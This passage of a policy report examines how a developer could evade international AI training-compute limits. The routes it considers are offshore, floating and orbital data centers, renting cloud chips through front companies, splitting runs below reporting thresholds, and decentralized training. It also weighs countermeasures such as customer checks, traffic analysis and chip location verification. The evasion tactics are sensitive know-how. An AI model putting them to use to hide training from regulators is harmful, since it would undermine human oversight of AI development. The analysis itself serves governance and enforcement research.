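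Disconnection would matter more once the developer began to sell access to the model, because customers would have to reach the service and any network along the way could refuse to carry its traffic. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that inference, the computing that answers users' queries, depends far more on location than training does, because users notice delays. Text needs little bandwidth. A user who receives 50 tokens a second needs only about 200 bytes a second, so even HavenCo's link could have carried the text for 80 users at once.

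If disconnected, the developer could copy the model to a disk and sell access from somewhere else. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 H100s, a tiny fraction of the number that trained it. Opponents would then have to chase a small service that can change hosts, much as spammers did. Disconnection could reduce revenue from a forbidden model, but it would hardly slow the training.

### Payments before the run

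A training run the developer funds in advance has no customers whose payments a bank could refuse, unlike the shops that sold pirated software. During the 90 days, the developer mainly pays for staff and power, and the host state's own banks can process those payments. The large payments come earlier, when lenders, insurers and equipment sellers can still refuse to deal with the developer.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries and values a site in the United States at about $10 billion over twelve years. It notes that debt-financed projects often have to secure the money in advance, and that delays can make the deal collapse. Lenders would have a further reason to avoid a haven, because most of their collateral would be chips, which they would need a local court's help to repossess. A state that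 ignores foreign judgments to protect a developer from regulators may also ignore judgments won by the developer's creditors.

Insurance would be expensive but might be affordable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, after fighting between the United States and Iran began in 2026. At that price, covering the $1.4 billion site would cost $70 million. If insurers refused to cover the site, lenders would probably withdraw too, but a developer spending its own money could take the risk.

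The largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to the same source, and the example site would cost about 0.2 percent of that. But companies this rich have offices, staff and customers in the countries most likely to join an agreement, so a court there could punish them without acting against the site itself. HavenCo's customers were vulnerable in the same way. Payment pressure would be least effective against a developer with nothing left to lose in member states, or one funded by the host state. Gulf states already invest sovereign wealth in AI infrastructure, as Brookings notes, although nothing suggests that they intend to shelter anyone from a limit.

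### Chips, spare parts and power

Chips are the most obvious supply to cut off, since fewer than 20 factories make them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips could be identified. Refusing to sell those chips would therefore hurt almost any developer, but the refusal has to come before delivery, because installed chips keep working without the seller's consent.

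A ban on spare parts probably could not stop a training run that had already started. If the example site broke down as often per chip as Meta's Llama 3 run did, it would have about 15 unexpected interruptions a day, or 1,400 over the 90 days. Many of these would need only a restart or a small repair. Even if every interruption destroyed a chip, the site would lose about 4 percent of its chips. The developer could buy that many spares at the start. A ban would do more damage over several years, as equipment wore out and the developer wanted newer chips for its next model.

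The need for power equipment gives opponents more time to intervene. A large site needs transformers, generators and cooling systems, and Brookings warns that supplies of key components can become bottlenecks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Opponents of an openly announced site would therefore have around two years to persuade suppliers not to sell to it, whereas McColo's opponents had only a few days to stop its customers from getting established elsewhere.

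But delay alone might not deter the developer. A one-year delay costs the modelled American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value. In a normal market, a late developer also falls behind its competitors. If the limit held everywhere else, an evader would have fewer competitors, so it might be more willing than an ordinary company to wait for parts.

### Whether operators are the new upstream providers

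The owner of a data center often hires another company to run it. Governments could put pressure on these operators, just as Krebs's evidence put pressure on McColo's two upstream providers. International law allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, so a foreign operator's home government has a legal claim on a site its police cannot enter.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often this would apply. They searched public sources country by country and found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity because few projects have public chip counts. They counted a company as an operator if it runs the data center or provides cloud services from it.

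| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | almost 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American companies' share of the investment could be higher than 48 percent, because 36 percent of the investment is in projects with no known operator. The share would be about 75 percent if those projects resemble the others, and would stay at 48 percent if they all have local operators. However, the researchers probably missed many projects in China, where American operators may be rarer, and counting those would lower the American share. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf states' large AI deals with the United States.

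The paper combines its result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent means the U.S. government could have a legal claim on 76 percent of the total. This calculation is loose because the 48 percent is a share of money in a sample of announced projects, while the 46 percent is a share of capacity from another source.

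A legal claim also gives less control than McColo's upstream providers had. They could cut McColo off using their own equipment, and the police in their country would have protected their right to do so. An American operator could withdraw its staff and shut off the software it controls, but the machines would still be in the host country. The host government could order local employees to keep working, or could transfer the site to another company. Richardson and colleagues accept that a claim to jurisdiction does not guarantee control, and they expect Washington to have to negotiate with host countries over it.

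The sites in the study hired American companies when no training limit gave them a reason not to. A developer planning to break a limit would have such a reason, and would more likely use its own staff or a local company from the start. The 48 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of how much existing capacity an agreement could reach through American companies than of what would happen at a purpose-built haven.

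Doing without foreign operators may still be difficult. The researchers found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12 percent of all projects but 36 percent of those in Russia, for reasons ranging from scarce resources to regulation. Russia has sheltered bulletproof hosts for two decades, but these setbacks suggest it would find an AI data center harder to provide. The comparison is rough, because Japan, Ireland and the Netherlands also had above-average rates, and newspapers in some countries report such problems more readily than those in others.

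### A site too expensive to abandon

MaxiDed's customers treated servers as disposable. Even those with a 19 percent chance of losing a server early lost only about 4 percent of their rent on average. The developer of the example site owns the equipment and would lose all of it if the site were lost. If the chance of that were also 19 percent, the average loss would be 19 percent of $1.4 billion, or $266 million.

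A few takedowns barely disrupted a bulletproof host, and its opponents had to keep repeating them. One successful takedown might be enough to stop an offshore AI data center, because the developer could not simply rent a replacement. Few data centers have 32,000 chips free, and the companies that own them would be under the same pressure.

The model is much easier to save than the building. Developers regularly store copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. Such a copy includes extra numbers that the training method uses, and typically needs around 14 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, this is 14 terabytes, which takes about 31 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the developer sent a copy abroad every week and the site was raided on day 60, it would lose the site but at most about a week's progress, though it would need another large site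 to finish the run.

Brookings notes that H100s are small enough to smuggle, unlike some larger chips such as the Cerebras WSE-3. With enough warning, a developer could unplug its 4,000 or so servers and ship them to another country. The servers would be useless there without a building, cooling and 48 MW of power, which take about two years to prepare. The Russian Business Network, by contrast, needed only two days' notice to prepare its move to new addresses. The developer could pay for a second, empty site in advance, but investigators could see it from above like any other.

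### Ships and platforms

A floating data center could sail away from an unfriendly government, but it would still be subject to the law. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and a warship of any country may board a ship that has no nationality. A developer that moved to sea would therefore depend on a flag state instead of a host state, and the flag state would probably be less able to defend it.

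Fixed platforms have even less freedom near land. The Law of the Sea Convention (United Nations, 1982) gives coastal states jurisdiction over artificial islands and similar installations in their exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore. Farther out, states may build installations that international law permits, but none can claim the surrounding sea as territory, and the owners' home countries could still apply their laws to them. A new Sealand would have to stand about 30 times as far from the coast as the original to escape Britain's zone, but the North Sea is so narrow that it would then be in another state's zone.

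The best-known plan to train AI at sea was fictional. On 30 October 2023, a company called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a solar-powered barge that would carry 10,000 H100s into international waters, beyond the reach of President Biden's new executive order on AI. The company claimed the barge would be a sovereign state under the Law of the Sea Convention and the Montevideo Convention. More than two million people saw the announcement, and several outlets, including DailyAI, reported the plan as real.

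Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that neither the AI company nor its barge was real. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", used AI-generated pictures on its website, and sold clothing and digital collectibles. Vice traced the project to Sterling Crispin, an artist and programmer, who answered questions in character. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*, he later insisted that Del Complex was a legally recognised company and that he did not deal in satire. He may well have registered a company, but he offered no evidence that the barge existed.

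Del Complex's barge would not have worked as announced. Data Center Dynamics put its power needs at 100 MW, which is more consistent with 10,000 eight-chip servers than with 10,000 single chips. Even 10,000 chips need about 15 MW. Solar panels in a sunny place produce perhaps 50 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so supplying 15 MW would have taken around 300,000 square metres of panels, about 540 times the area of Sealand's deck. Del Complex later added gas and steam turbines to the plan.

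A real ship would also depend on land for fuel. If the example site ran on diesel at sea, it would burn about 290,000 litres a day, or 26 million litres over the 90 days. Tankers would have to deliver it, and each tanker has a flag state, an insurer and a port that governments could pressure.

Companies are planning floating data centers, mostly to get power and space sooner than they could on land. The largest plan with a specific location is in Texas. According to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026), the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries expects to supply two 50 MW units, which would float on a river and take power from the local grid. No tenant had signed as of 1 December 2026. The article also cites Bloomberg's finding that no large floating data center operates anywhere today, and a Korean professor's warning that power and communication lines still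 have to come from land.

The other large designs also stay close to shore. Seatrium, a Singapore company, has designed a 30 MW barge that generates its own power but sits at a jetty, according to Offshore magazine's *Seatrium and Mocean push offshore data center concepts*. In Japan, Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Hitachi plan to convert old ships into data centers that would stay in port and use connections on land. The first would open no earlier than 2027, according to Maruccia's *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*. The startup Atomarine advertises platforms of 75 to 100 MW that can go "anywhere on Earth", but it illustrates them with computer renderings, and its *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* also describes them as coastal and connected to shore.

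Designs for the open ocean are much smaller or less advanced. Mocean Energy, a British company, proposes wave-powered units of 0.5 to 1 MW with satellite links, mainly for inference. The example site would need at least 48 of them, and they would have to exchange training data at speeds that satellite links are unlikely to provide. Panthalassa, an American startup, has raised $140 million for a similar idea, according to Rogelberg's *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (2026). Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil?* reports that the company plans pilots off Oregon and Washington and later fleets mostly in the Southern Hemisphere. Its first two prototypes carried no computing equipment.

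The largest offshore site already running may be an underwater data center near Shanghai. Sacra's *AI Compute Unlocks Commercial Wave Energy* reports that the 24 MW site, powered by offshore wind, came into full operation in May 2026. If this figure is right, a site that size filled with H100s could complete the example run in about 180 days. But its location off China's largest city leaves it highly exposed to its host state.

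A moored ship has one advantage over a building on land, which is that the developer could try to leave with the chips on board if it quarrelled with its host. HavenCo never had that option. But the developer would have to interrupt the run, get past the host's coastguard, and find another port with enough power.

### Orbit

Satellites are also subject to some state's law. Under the *Outer Space Treaty*, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The treaty also makes any state that launches the satellite, pays for or arranges the launch, or has the rocket leave from its territory or facility liable for damage the satellite causes. If there is more than one such launching state, the *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space* requires them to agree on which one will register the satellite.

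A permissive state could therefore become an orbital host by arranging a launch and registering the satellite. It would need a rocket and the consent of any other launching state. If the rocket left from a country that had joined the agreement, that country could refuse to license the launch. The treaty also requires states to authorize and continually supervise what private companies do in space, but this supervision can be limited. Project DISCO points out that the United States licenses launches and radio spectrum but has no specific rules for AI data centers in orbit.

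Some lawyers see a larger gap. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls jurisdiction over orbital data centers a "mirage", because the drafters of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty were thinking about weapons and hardware rather than data. The worry is reasonable for privacy law, where it may be unclear which country's rules cover a file on a satellite. It matters less for a limit on AI training, because the limit applies to the use of the hardware and the treaty is clear about who controls the hardware.

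Orbital data centers are at an early stage. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips, which can run for only about 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). In a vacuum, the satellite can shed heat only by radiating it, and the radiators are among its heaviest parts. The startup Starcloud put one H100 into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 7,900 years.

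SpaceX has much larger plans. It has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites and expects to begin deploying them as early as 2028. Its planned AI1 satellite would have 150 kW of power, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), so about 320 of them would match the example site's power. If SpaceX succeeds, large training runs in orbit may become possible, but an American company subject to American regulators would control the chips. The satellites would be hard to repair, and although police could not raid them, governments could still put pressure on the company's managers on the ground.

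### What the host state would have to do

Russia protected bulletproof hosts mostly by leaving them alone, and the hosts found their own servers and connections. An AI data center would need much more from the state where it was built. That state would have to let in the chips, allow about two years of construction, supply as much power as a small city uses, and keep refusing foreign demands until the training run was over.

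It might also have to defend the site by force. Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 caused structural damage and power cuts at three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and the fire-suppression systems added water damage. The strikes were wartime retaliation unrelated to limits on AI, but they show how vulnerable a large building at a known address is. Brookings warns that reinforced walls and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

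Governments that could not reach the developer would therefore press the host state, with more leverage than they had over web hosting. A small state that can build quickly usually depends on foreign chips, companies and trade. The United Arab Emirates had the shortest building time of the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, but American companies are central to its AI plans, and it would risk losing them if it hosted the developer. Russia has less cooperation to lose, but it would probably find the site harder to build. China has the industry and power to protect a developer for years, but if it stayed outside an agreement, the members would have a much bigger problem than one offshore company.

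The developer would also have little protection against its host. Brookings worries that host states could gain leverage even over the United States if American companies came to depend on data centers abroad, because moving them would cost so much. A private developer that had fled its own government would have nobody to complain to, as Lackey found on Sealand, and it would have far more to lose than he did. The host could raise the price of its protection during the training run or demand a copy of the finished model. Copying the model would take a few hours, and the host would then have much less reason to keep protecting the developer.

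## Hiding training in rented or scattered compute

A developer that builds its own offshore site puts $1.4 billion of equipment within reach of one host state. It could avoid this by renting chips from ordinary cloud companies through intermediaries, much as MaxiDed's merchants rented servers from 394 hosting companies. Renting this way would resemble modern bulletproof hosting more closely than building a data center on an offshore platform would. The work would run in known buildings alongside that of lawful customers, so satellite images would show nothing unusual, and nobody could disconnect a building without harming those customers. If the developer divided the work among several cloud companies, each would see only its part of the work.

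A developer that rents its chips also loses less in a takedown. If a cloud company closed its account, the developer would lose its prepaid rent and any progress since it last saved the model, but no chips.

Most remote rental of chips is lawful. Companies rent chips abroad for the same reasons they rent web servers there, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 forbids it. A rental would become a violation if an agreement capped the size of a training run and the developer hid that several rentals were parts of one run, or if the developer used a front company to get computing that a government had denied it. Smuggling is a separate offence, in which the chips themselves cross a border illegally, and the recipient can then run them without a cloud company.

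### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing jobs to avoid a regulation, usually by keeping each job below a reporting limit. The name comes from finance, where people split a large payment into small ones to avoid reports meant to catch money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives an example from a RAND model: training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

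The trick doesn't make the run legal under a rule that counts a model's total compute. It makes the violation harder to prove, because somebody has to discover that the 58 jobs belong together. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could do this. Their argument rests on five assumptions, and the record of hosting casts doubt on some of them:

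| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training | A divided run could also use smaller companies |
| Cloud companies can record each job's computation, speed and network traffic | They already collect most of this, according to the paper |
| They know who their customers are | MaxiDed's suppliers knew only its merchants |
| They report large jobs to one another or to a regulator | Only partly in place, and it needs several governments to cooperate |
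| A developer wants its model within about 18 months | Plausible, since a slower developer falls behind |

The proposed method has two stages. In the first, the cloud company checks each job against limits on total computation, speed, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total computation low enough to include the parts of a divided run. If the law requires a report at 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, they would examine jobs from 10²⁴.

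The second stage adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the total computation passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer. Adding fake activity to disguise a job would not help the developer, because the training would still need the same amount of computation.

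Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real cloud workloads, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise. Their speed limit suggests there could be many. They would set it so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this works out at

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

or about 1,100 H100s at peak speed. Any customer with more chips than that could face an inspection, even if it only used them to answer users' queries. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training, but many more companies can afford a thousand chips.

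The method also examines one customer at a time. It would work well against a developer that opened several accounts in its own name or in names that the cloud companies could trace to it. But if several front companies each rented part of the compute, the method would treat them as separate customers unless somebody had already connected them.

### Why training is hard to divide

Phishing sites on separate rented servers can run independently, but the parts of a training run have to exchange data. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups average their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second.

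Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for a model with 671 billion parameters, trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each parameter's change takes 32 bits, and the data has to travel out and back:

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

The model needs about 235,000 such updates, so the communication alone would take more than 5,000 years.

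Researchers have reduced this burden in two main ways. The first is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Epoch AI reports that groups can wait up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. The copies diverge during those steps, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site, but nobody has tried it.

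The second way is to send less each time. The groups can round the numbers to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. Contributors trained the model Covenant-72B over the Internet in return for rewards. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146. The two methods together cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

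The paper also reports that each round took 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with that much compression, one contributor's update comes to about 2 gigabytes, and downloading the updates of 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The connections may have been faster than the paper states. Either way, each contributor moved roughly 2 terabytes a day at regular intervals, a pattern that a cloud company could look for.

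A training run is also becoming less vulnerable to the loss of one supplier. MaxiDed's customers could tolerate takedowns because each server did a small job that could restart elsewhere. Covenant-72B's training continued as at least 70 contributors came and went, with about 17 taking part at a time on average. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes tests in which Google's system kept training after whole groups of chips failed and resumed using them when they recovered. If a cloud company expelled one part of a run built like this, the rest could continue, though more slowly.

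### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. Large companies use them to link their own distant data centers, while communities use them to pool smaller machines over the Internet.

Google's work is an example of the first. Douillard reports that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly provide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single sites first. Satellites could detect sites of that size, so the main risk to an agreement would be a rule that counted each site's work separately.

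Training runs over the Internet are much smaller. Their compute figures in the table are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The exam scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects where guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10²⁴ FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3% | not reported |
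| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% | 67.1 |

Covenant-72B was by far the best of these models. It scored slightly higher on this exam than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much data, and it did about as well on most of the other tests. But LLaMA 2 was an old model by then. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. Consilience scored no better than guessing, so a lot of compute spread over the Internet does not guarantee a capable model.

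Two companies claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B became news. Its announcement doesn't say how much data the model was trained on, so the compute can't be calculated from it. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes training a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 single chips in five data centers. His company stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Cruz calls it a demonstration rather than a complete training run.

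The training runs for Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B divided the model itself among the machines. No machine has to hold the whole model, so people with modest equipment can join. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days and were 63 percent as efficient as a conventional cluster. No participant in that run ever held the complete model.

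Covenant-72B was trained with less than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training. That threshold is the lowest among the four proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten found. One of the others starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and two start at 10²⁷. The draft agreement would still have covered all four runs in the table, because it requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP.

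### How fast the gap could close

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the Internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, such as Grok 4. The compute used in Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak rate.

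If Internet training runs grew 20-fold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within about three months and 10²⁵ within about a year. These dates are probably too early, because much of the past growth came from a tiny starting point. Even so, an Internet run could break a strict ban long before it produced a leading model, because the ban's threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps moving.

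The existing runs do not show that anyone could train a model this way in secret. Strangers trained Covenant-72B and coordinated through a public blockchain, so anyone could watch. They exchanged updates through a single commercial storage service, Cloudflare's, and Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by refusing to host them. A secret developer could not recruit publicly and would have to buy or rent all the machines itself.

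Seferis and Fist gave three reasons why scattered training was unlikely to escape their method. The data exchanges would still be large, they would come at regular intervals, and researchers had tested scattered training only on small models, with up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, with 72 times as many parameters, has weakened the third reason, but its traffic supports the first two. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost without exchanging data.

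Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that scattered hardware could exceed existing and proposed thresholds, but that efficiency would fall and costs would rise steeply as runs grew larger. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a completed run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if these methods keep scaling, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically.

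Some later stages of training are easier to scatter. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Separate machines can produce the answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need to communicate much less. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban later-stage training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training a new model, and the lower limit may be harder to enforce.

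### Identity checks on customers

The most direct way to counter hidden rental is to make cloud companies verify who their customers are. Seferis and Fist say companies already have to do this, but they name no law that requires it, and the details they list, such as a billing address and card data, would identify only the person who opened the account.

MaxiDed's suppliers had that much information about its merchants, but it did not lead them to MaxiDed. A proper check of a merchant's passport would have confirmed that the merchant was a real person who was paying for the server. To find the final customer, the cloud company and every reseller would have to ask whom their buyer was acting for, and the check would fail if even one reseller was careless or dishonest.

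Training would be harder to hide than MaxiDed's business because the orders are much larger. Cruz gives a rental price of $1.25 an hour for an A100, an older chip than the H100. Even at that price, 5,000 chips for 90 days would cost $13.5 million, four times what MaxiDed took in over seven years. A cloud company has good reason to investigate a customer that spends this much, whereas checking the buyer of a $146 server would cost more than the sale was worth. But a well-funded front company could still look to it like an ordinary AI startup.

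Richardson and colleagues traced 48 percent of foreign data center investment to American operators, so an American law on identity checks could reach well beyond American territory. A developer could respond by renting from non-American operators.

### Reports of large orders

A register of large orders could combine information held by separate cloud companies. MaxiDed's two main merchants rented from company after company, but each company knew only about its own sales to them. A shared register would have revealed the pattern, even without MaxiDed's name, if it had included orders as small as theirs. It would have been less useful if the merchants had bought under many different names.

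Investigators can also connect the parts of a divided training run through the traffic between its machines. The run produces regular traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts, whereas MaxiDed's servers had no need to communicate with one another. Seferis and Fist propose that regulators look for this traffic across all customers instead of within each account. Regulators would need traffic records from every company involved, and better compression would leave less traffic to detect.

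Existing reporting duties mostly apply to developers. According to Rahman, a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until January 2025. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European and Californian laws also put duties on the developer, but a developer hiding a run would not report it. Seferis and Fist's plan needs cloud companies to report instead, and the two describe this reporting as only partially implemented.

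### Checks on the chips themselves

Response times could also show roughly where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that exchange signals with servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could use another device to answer in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips would probably need better security before the method could be used.

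Location checks could expose smuggled chips but not hidden rental, because a rented chip in a lawful data center is where it should be, whoever is using it. MaxiDed's suppliers always knew where their servers were, but location alone could not show who was using them.

Other checks do not depend on the customer's name. Baker and colleagues distinguish finding hidden data centers from accounting for the work done in known ones, which is the task that applies to rented training. A data center could keep records of what its chips did, let inspectors repeat a sample of the work, and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. This would work no matter how many resellers stood between the data center and the developer. However, repeating the work requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider a difficult requirement to meet.

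They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with one another, but their link to everything else is only fast enough to send text to users, not to share training updates. Compressing updates as much as Covenant-72B did brings the bandwidth they need closer to that of text, so the link might now have to be slower than seemed necessary in 2024.

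*The Closing Window* (2026) lists further options, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and monitoring smaller clusters, which it warns would be more intrusive. Internet providers could also search for suspicious transfers, though a skilled developer might evade detection. Rahman adds forensic accounting and whistleblowers, who could connect a front company to its real owner when technical records cannot. Limiting connections and inspecting past work both require access to the data center, which a host state outside the agreement could refuse.
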